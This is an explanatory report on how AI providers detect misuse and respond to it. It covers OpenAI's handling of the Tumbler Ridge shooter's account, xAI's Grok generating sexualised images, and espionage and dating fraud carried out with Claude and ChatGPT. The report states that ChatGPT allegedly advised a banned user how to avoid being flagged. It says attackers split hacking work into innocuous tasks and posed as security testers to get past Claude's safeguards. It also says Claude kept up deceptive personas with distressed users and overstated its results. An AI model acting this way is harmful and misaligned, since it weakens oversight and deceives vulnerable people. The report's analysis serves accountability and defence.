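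The lawsuits continued after these changes. By early September 2026, people had filed more than 30 suits against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, not counting new suits over Tumbler Ridge, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In June, Florida had become the first state to sue. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks.

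### The account that OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had flagged the account and staff had then reviewed it to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for referral at the time. OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that the account had been misused in "furtherance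 of violent activities" (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*).

Other accounts suggest more disagreement inside the company. Mother Jones (2026) describes an alarmed safety team and a staff debate, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, about whether to notify the police. Company leaders then decided that the case did not meet the threshold. The people suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI says it considered a referral and concluded that the evidence fell short.

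She got around the ban by using a second account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for recognising banned people who open new accounts, but discovered hers only after the police released her name. It then gave that account to the police. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026)).

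In September 2026 Mother Jones published what it said were parts of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations. It reported that OpenAI had banned her first account for discussing an attack on a well-known shopping mall, and that ChatGPT later advised her, on her second account, how to avoid being flagged again (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT helped a banned user evade OpenAI's monitoring, and the less alarming logs that followed would have made her look less dangerous than she was.

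In its defence, OpenAI says that her use of the account fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about 3 from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. These dates run well past the June ban, so the figures must include at least some of her use of the second account. The British Columbia government and the local school district say the full record contains more than 29,000 messages on over 4,000 pages. The two sides may be counting different things; for example, only the larger count may include ChatGPT's replies.

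### What OpenAI changed and what governments asked for

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and asked it to explain its threshold for reporting threats (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The federal government also threatened to legislate unless the company made changes, according to The Logic. OpenAI met Solomon and other ministers on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

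She wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referral several months earlier, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Staff could now identify a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under these rules, OpenAI would have referred the account that it banned in June 2025. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed. If they changed soon after the ban, OpenAI would have had a reason to review borderline cases it had recently closed, including this one.

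O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, referrals to local sources of help, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April, Altman published a letter expressing regret that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. OpenAI set out its policy on violence the same month. Reviewers look at the context of flagged activity, because software may detect a worrying signal but not identify the person's intent. They dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or act on it. If they ban someone, OpenAI also aims to ban that person's other accounts and block new ones. The person can appeal.

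Canadian critics wanted rules that did not depend on the company. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the federal government to include chatbots in its planned online harms law. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, objected that restricting young people's access would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour from a user of any age. CIPPIC also mentioned talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police.

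British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its exchanges with Van Rootselaar. When the company did not comply, the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the material. By 30 October OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). The commissioner is examining how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies and whether those replies could influence behaviour, which is compatible with other officials' criticism that OpenAI kept information to itself.

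### The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge

Seven families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting had sued OpenAI in California by the start of September 2026, when lawyers announced another 30 suits for school staff and pupils (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province sued OpenAI later that month for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). By November there were 41 suits.

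OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada, because the victims, police officers, mental health providers and school officials are there, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). On 18 November it asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41. It made three main arguments:

- The First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the United States, protects conversations with chatbots.
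- OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. California law makes licensed psychotherapists protect third parties from dangerous patients in some circumstances, and one victim's husband had invoked that duty, but neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.
- ChatGPT is a changing online service and not a fixed, tangible product, so the law on defective products does not apply to it.

The third argument concerns closed access. OpenAI can keep changing ChatGPT because it runs the model on its own servers, and it gives this as a reason it should not be liable as a manufacturer would be. The plaintiffs can argue the opposite, since a company that watches its product in use and can change it at any time has more chances to prevent harm than a manufacturer whose goods have left the factory.

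On 3 December Corley rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the conversations secret. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, Canadian privacy considerations and the Stored Communications Act, a US law on the disclosure of electronic messages. She found that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. She ordered the parties to file the complaints publicly on 8 December, with weapon-making instructions and one person's name removed, and gave them about three weeks to propose what to black out in the full logs (Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026)). She had scheduled a 17 December hearing on whether to move the cases to Canada.

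Her order concerns access to the records and does not decide whether OpenAI is liable. It gives the public a rare chance to compare a provider's account of its monitoring with the actual conversations.

### Why most alarms would be false

A provider trying to prevent a shooting has to find a few dangerous people among a vast number of harmless ones, and even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Deciding whether to call the police is therefore harder for OpenAI before a shooting than it may seem afterward.

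A hypothetical service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,200, or one in a million, are planning serious violence. Its detector identifies 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

- Dangerous users flagged: 90 per cent of 1,200, or 1,080.
- Harmless users flagged: 0.1 per cent of 1,199,998,800, or about 1.2 million.

The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is therefore 1,080 divided by about 1,201,080, or 0.09 per cent. More generally, if *b* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* the share of those whom the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users whom it wrongly flags, the chance is

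*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the chance that an alarm is right depends mostly on the false-positive rate, *f*. Catching all 1,200 dangerous users would hardly change that chance, while cutting *f* to a tenth would make each alarm about ten times as likely to be right.

The same detector would do far better with suicidal planning, because it is much more common. If 1.2 million of 800 million users show signs of it, the detector would flag 1.08 million of them and about 800,000 others, so more than half of its alarms would be correct. A provider can reasonably respond to such alarms with mild measures, such as showing a helpline number or passing the conversation to a safer model, since a false alarm then does little harm. Sending the police to every flagged user would be harder to justify, because false alarms would do more harm.

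### What human review changes

A second stage of human review removes most false alarms but also some true ones. Suppose reviewers read all 1.2 million flagged cases and refer 80 per cent of the dangerous users and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Stricter reviewers, who want clear evidence of a plan, might refer 40 per cent of the dangerous users and 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous users referred | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are right | Dangerous users missed |
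|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 1,080 | 1,200,000 | 0.09% | 120 |
| Review with a low threshold | 864 | 12,000 | 6.7% | 336 |
| Review with a high threshold | 432 | 120 | 78% | 768 |

With a high threshold, most referrals are right, but the service misses nearly two thirds of the dangerous users. With a low threshold, it finds twice as many dangerous users but also reports 12,000 harmless people to the police. For comparison, OpenAI disclosed the content of only 84 accounts in response to ordinary government requests in the second half of 2025. That figure excludes cases that OpenAI refers to the authorities on its own initiative.

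The review also takes a lot of work. At ten minutes per case, 1.2 million cases would take 200,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 5,000 people. A provider can reduce the number of cases by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector then misses more of the dangerous users, and no person reviews them.

Real reviewers may be less accurate than the hypothetical ones. People who read only the flagged message are likely to make some of the same mistakes as the software, such as treating a crime novelist's writing as a threat. They need other information, such as earlier conversations, previous flags or a specialist's judgement. Even then, a provider knows only what the user has typed, so it does not know whether the person owns a gun or has frightened a teacher.

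Base rates explain why OpenAI could not refer every account that its software flagged, but they do not fully explain its decision in June 2025. Van Rootselaar's account had already passed from the software to people who debated whether to call the police, and such accounts are presumably far more likely to be dangerous than the average flagged account. O'Leary did not say how many accounts reached that stage. OpenAI could have referred them all without burdening anyone much if there were a few dozen a year, but its caution is easier to understand if there were tens of thousands.

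### Where to set the threshold for calling the police

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that a user is dangerous, *q* the chance that the police would prevent the attack if the provider told them, *L* the harm of the attack and *C* the harm of a wrongful referral. A referral does more good than harm on average when

*pqL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose an attack is 100 times as bad as a wrongful referral. If the police would always prevent the attack, the provider should refer anyone whose chance of being dangerous is above about 1 per cent. Referrals at the low threshold in the table, where the chance is 6.7 per cent, meet this standard. If the police would prevent only one attack in ten, the chance has to be above about 9 per cent, and the same referrals no longer meet the standard.

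Supporters of a lower threshold can argue that 100 is far too small a number for a crime that killed eight people. They can also point out that a ban alone does little to protect the public, because the person may open another account, as Van Rootselaar did. The police can combine a provider's warning with what they, a school or a doctor already know. OpenAI itself argues that the lawsuits should move to Canada because much of the evidence about what caused the shooting is there. People who plan violence may not tell a chatbot their target, means and date, which OpenAI has accepted by changing its criteria.

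Privacy is the most general objection to a lower threshold for referral. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and most of the people a low threshold exposes have done nothing wrong. Some users already object to any human review. Two of them have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let "strangers" at outside companies read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A lower threshold would require more such reading and more reports to the police.

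Wrongful police contact can leave a person with a police record or lead to somebody being injured. An officer responding to a report of planned violence may expect an armed suspect and find a frightened person with psychosis, or a teenager who was writing a horror story. These harms belong in *C*, and they are probably greatest for people in mental distress, whose messages may be especially likely to alarm a reviewer.

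People who need help may also stop asking for it. If 1 per cent of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning kept silent because they feared the police, 12,000 people a week would lose whatever help ChatGPT gives them, including the suggestion to call a helpline. Some might move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. This effect is hard to measure because a provider's logs contain only what people still choose to write. A provider can reduce the effect by treating suicide differently from violence towards others and telling users clearly which conversations it may report.

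On balance, the case for a lower threshold is strong once trained staff have read an account's history and see a serious risk of violence to others, but weak for alarms that no person has reviewed, since more than 99.9 per cent of those in the example are false. A referral also need not go straight to the police. The proposal that independent Canadian experts assess flagged conversations would add a third stage of review, by people with no commercial interest in the outcome. However, they would have to work quickly, and more strangers would read private conversations.

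## How xAI responded to sexualised images made with Grok

At the end of 2025, people began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. They asked in public posts on the social network X, and Grok posted the resulting images there too. xAI therefore had a simpler problem than OpenAI, whose reviewers had to interpret private conversations. xAI also owned X, so one company controlled the model, the users' accounts and the platform where the images appeared. xAI still took about two weeks to block most of these requests.

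### How the images spread

On X, anyone could reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to change it. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, dates the launch of this image-editing feature to 29 December 2025. Two days later Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. A New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

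Kotaku traces the wider outcry to a Guardian story in early January. Wired and Bloomberg then reported that Grok was producing thousands of sexualised images an hour. On 5 January a woman who had found a sexualised picture of herself wrote, "Immediately delete this." Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X the same day.

Users did not have to trick the model. Simple, direct requests were enough, as AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* found.

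### What the estimates measured

Three groups estimated the scale from public posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) studied images for the research group AI Forensics. Conger and colleagues used two AI models, one to find images of women and one to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample and used AI to help analyse it.

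| Estimate | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in "minimal attire"; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million; about 23,000 of these showed children |

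The totals differ mainly because the groups counted different things. The New York Times counted only women and gave a cautious estimate. CCDH included men and children, and classed images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so an ordinary beach picture could count. It also did not establish how many people had agreed to the editing, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

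The estimate for children rests on 101 images in CCDH's sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could move the estimate further in either direction. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The evidence doesn't support that wording, because 23,000 is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and a court might not classify every sexualised picture of a child as an image of child sexual abuse. Bouchaud's 2 per cent isn't comparable, because it covers images of any kind, includes 18-year-olds, and relies on Google's Gemini model to guess ages.

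CCDH was also in a legal dispute with Musk, who sued it in 2023 over an earlier study of X and was appealing against the dismissal of that case in January 2026. Its estimate is nonetheless of the same order of magnitude as the newspaper's. xAI could have settled the matter with an exact count from its own records, but outsiders could only estimate. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual images on the platform. None of the three estimates includes images that people made privately in Grok's app.

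### The restrictions and what remained possible

X's first reported step was to remove the media tab from Grok's account, according to a headline that Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* lists. This made the images harder to browse but did not stop Grok from making them. The later restrictions came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Only paying users can create or edit images through Grok's account on X | Free users could edit images with a button on X, or in Grok's app and website |
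| 14 January | Grok's account no longer edits real people into revealing clothing, for any user | Some requests still worked; the app and website still made sexual images |
| 14 January | X blocks the generation of such images of real people in countries where they are illegal | Users elsewhere were not covered by this block |
| Early 2026 | The separate Grok service blocks images of real people in revealing clothing | Reuters still obtained sexualised images of people |
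| By October | People with UK internet addresses can't make or view pornography with Grok's image generator | The block applies only to the UK |

The New York Times and Fortune (2026) differ by a day on when the first restriction, a paywall, took effect. The paywall considerably reduced the number of images Grok generated, and verified users' share of them rose from 22 per cent to nearly all. AI Forensics concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". One argument for the paywall was that xAI could identify paying users more easily because it held their credit card details. But The Verge tested other routes to Grok's image editing with free accounts and obtained a full "nudify" edit.

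The second restriction also covered paying users, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that around half of the images in its sample showed people in minimal attire in late December, but less than 10 per cent did by 13 and 14 January. On 15 January, however, The Washington Times (2026) cited several reports that the block was not yet working, and TechSpot mentioned reports that people could easily get round it. A week later, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

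Grok's own app and website were slower to change. Ofcom says the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, restricted images of real people there around when the investigation opened. Yet on 22 January Conger and colleagues reported that the restrictions on X did not extend to the app or website. The app and website restrictions may have come later than Ofcom's wording suggests, or they may have had gaps. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters had obtained sexualised images from Grok even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the Grok platform.

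X deleted only some of the images Grok had already posted. Holyrood reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on 15 January.

### X's explanation

X said it removed illegal content, suspended the accounts responsible and worked with the authorities. It also said that anyone who used Grok to make unlawful images would face consequences, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk described the British response as an excuse for censorship, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. X and xAI did not answer the New York Times' questions, so there is little public explanation of why the restrictions took so long.

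xAI's model made the picture and xAI's account published it on X, so the company could have stopped it at either point. Punishing the user afterwards does not help the person in the picture. X nevertheless treats Grok as a tool and holds the user responsible, which would be reasonable for software that a person runs at home.

Removing the images after Grok had posted them was also impractical at this scale. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. At one minute per image, reviewing them would take more than 400 moderators working eight-hour shifts.

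### Why xAI did not act sooner

Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for xAI's response. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of sexualised images of women and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of all other images. If 41 in every 100 images are sexualised, the filter blocks 36.9 of those and 5.9 of the others, so about 86 per cent of its blocks are right. False alarms are a much smaller problem here than in the search for violent ChatGPT users, because sexualised images were so common. A wrongful block also does much less harm, since the user only loses a picture. The filter can't detect whether somebody consented, but a provider can refuse to make any sexualised edits of real people, as X eventually did.

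Weak testing probably explains part of the failure. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and according to Vergnolle, none of its three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". This misuse was already well known, unlike medical spam from GPT-3 or Bing Chat's shifts in tone. Websites for undressing people in photos existed before Grok, and a tester could have found the fault with a single request. But better tests would have helped only before the launch, because by early January the images were publicly visible on X.

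xAI also had few people to respond. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. Such a small team could easily miss a problem or take days to fix it. Staffing doesn't explain why the first substantial measure was a paywall, though, or why the free editing button stayed. Those were decisions about the product.

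Product policy is the explanation with the strongest support in the public record. xAI had marketed a "spicy" mode for Grok and allowed sexual content that other providers refuse. Musk promoted the bikini images, including one of himself. That picture harmed nobody and did not invite users to undress strangers, but by promoting it he signalled to users, and presumably to staff, that such pictures were acceptable. After the outcry, X restricted what Grok could do on X but left it more freedom in the Grok app. This pattern is consistent with xAI wanting to keep sexual images as a feature and cutting back only where the pressure was greatest.

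Commercial interest may have shaped that policy. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history. He did not mention the images. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That suspicion remains unproven, and the engagement could have had other causes. No published document shows that xAI weighed revenue against the harm.

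### What regulators in the UK and the EU did

Several countries investigated Grok or blocked it. The UK and the EU relied on online platform laws that require companies to assess a risky feature before launch and reduce its risks afterwards.

Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. It is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before significantly changing the service, took suitable steps to stop UK users from seeing illegal images, and removed such images quickly (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to have the service blocked.

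By its October update, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but had not issued a provisional decision. It had also found that users who had not proved their age could view some pornography on X. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints.

Ofcom could not investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok service. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Act covers AI images shared on a social network like any other post, but excludes chatbots that only talk to their user, don't search several websites and can't produce pornography. Grok's ability to make pornography may explain why Ofcom could press for limits to protect children, though it still lacked power over the private creation of illegal images. Ofcom negotiated the UK restrictions on the app. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked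 the High Court to order permanent safeguards against sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*).

The European Commission first ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. In late January it opened a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before adding features with a critical impact on those risks (Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026)). X's three reports suggest that it did not assess Grok's risks, although X might argue that Grok lies outside its service. But Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, and concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system and that the reports should have covered it.

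In early December, eleven months after the images appeared, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X broke the law over Grok. The Commission had by then fined only two companies under the DSA, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. One was X, but its €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, concerned deceptive design, advertising and access for researchers. The regulators' early pressure coincided with real restrictions, so the threat of a penalty may have achieved more than the formal cases have so far.

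On 2 December 2026 the EU also began to enforce a ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards, which can include abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Breaches of the ban, which is part of the AI Act, can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

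Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new provisions when it has not enforced the old ones. The slow DSA case supports her view, but the ban goes further than the old provisions by applying to the provider of an AI system even when no social network spreads the images. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible and three countries had not appointed a regulator, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

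### What a provider must monitor and report

Other laws require providers to report serious incidents after release. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises such models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Separate monitoring and reporting rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software, and would not normally apply to an image generator.

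The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives more detail. Its safety and security chapter, the only one that xAI signed, commits providers to monitor their models after release. Suggested methods include user feedback, channels for reporting problems, checks of social media and logging that protects privacy. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved:

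- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment

If the incident continues, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

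The Grok images could fall under the 15-day rule, since digitally undressing someone without consent can cause serious mental harm and violate their right to privacy. But xAI might reply that a separate, smaller model made the images and that Article 55 does not apply to that model. The Commission could not fine providers under these rules until August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, while the images were spreading. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights, tampering with them and loss of control of a model count as critical safety incidents if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a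 "catastrophic" risk also counts, as do some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. Sexualised images don't count as a critical safety incident, however many there are, and neither would a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge.

| Law | Main duty | Would it have covered the Grok images? |
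|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Assess and reduce risks, including before a critical new feature | Yes on X, if Grok counts as part of X or a related system |
| UK Online Safety Act | Assess significant changes first; prevent and remove illegal content | Yes on X; not their creation in the separate Grok service |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Report serious incidents, here within 15 days | Arguably |
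| EU AI Act, ban of December 2026 | Offer no such system without adequate safeguards | Yes, but it came too late |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | No |

Even if the 15-day rule applied, the AI Office would have learned little from a report about the images on X. If the 15 days ran from Ofcom's first contact on 5 January, xAI would have had until 20 January to report, and by then newspapers had been covering the episode for more than two weeks. A report about the images made in Grok's app would have been more useful, because people made them in private and only xAI had the records.

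## How espionage and fraud carried out with Claude and ChatGPT were found

Outsiders could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. But when a spy or a fraudster uses a closed model, only the provider has the records, and most of what the public knows comes from reports the companies choose to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse.

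### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a few of the break-ins succeeded.

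The hackers had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might test a password while another sorted stolen data. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also claimed to be testing clients' defences for security firms, which is work that many honest users of Claude do. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

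Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people still did the hardest part, building the software. He thought the same operation would have needed about ten people without AI. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries.

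Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, the hackers' software sent thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than anyone could type. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran for days or months before anyone noticed.

The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its staff used Claude to analyse the large amount of data, and used the logs to help work out who was responsible. The group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Many offices in the same time zone would fit that pattern, but Klein also cited the choice of targets and similarities to earlier Chinese operations.

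Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the hackers had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams, but could not follow those teams unless they also used Claude. Banning hackers' accounts also does not remove the hackers from networks they have already entered.

### What outsiders could check

Security researchers complained that Anthropic's 2025 report was of little use to them because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as web domains or network addresses, that defenders can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added that the hackers used standard techniques that existing tools could detect. A consultant quoted by The Stack said the report was mostly showing off and had little value.

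Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. But she pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable Claude's work was. In its summary of the case, Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Outsiders had no records to check the original claim against.

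Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Such sharing depends partly on the law. A 2015 act shields companies from liability when they share data about threats, but it was due to expire in January 2026, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). At a congressional hearing in December 2025, where an Anthropic manager testified, Representative Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year extension.

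Anthropic went further in its next major report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which included technical indicators that defenders can use to find out whether they were targets of several operations. For one fraud network, these indicators included domains, a network address and the names of mobile apps. Outside organisations also had independent evidence about some of the cases. Microsoft had already described one group's method of attacking hotel guests over Wi-Fi, and a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

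This answers only part of the criticism. Easterly wanted to know how much Claude contributed, and an indicator can only confirm that an attack took place.

### When single requests look ordinary

The fraud network belonged to an app studio in China, which Anthropic calls GTG-15001. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talking to at least 25,000 people. Claude ran the personas and handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. Users who used up their quota had to buy coins to keep talking. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to do things Claude could not, such as appear on video calls.

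Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few cases it recognised the harm in its written reasoning but did not change its reply.

According to Anthropic, the studio's standing instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. This account is mostly convincing, because a lonely person who knows they are talking to an AI may receive the same messages as one who doesn't. But Anthropic also reports that the studio instructed the personas never to disclose that they were automated and to deflect requests for video calls. Software could have searched for such instructions. They don't prove fraud, since a game might also require its characters to stay in role, but they are a reason to look at how the customer advertises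 its product.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a dating scam that was easier to recognise. The scammers, probably in Cambodia, targeted Indonesian men and also used ChatGPT for office work. They had it write daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract in a final payment. Some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. A provider is much more likely to understand a fraud when the scammers use the model to run the business as well as to write to victims.

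Anthropic also found a Russian procurement operation, GTG-27006, through its office work. Someone who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look up suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. The goods included German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and several thousand solar wafers for use in space. Anthropic believes they were probably for Russian government and defence customers, though it couldn't confirm this for every order. It calls each request "individually mundane", and a classifier that blocked such requests would also block many ordinary buyers.

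In briefings for the bureau's director, the manager explained that European controls prevented direct supply and that the goods would reach Russia through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". The e-mails to suppliers described the buyer as a research organisation without naming it. Either set of documents might pass a quick check, but together they show that the buyer was misleading its suppliers to get round trade controls.

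### How weak evidence adds up

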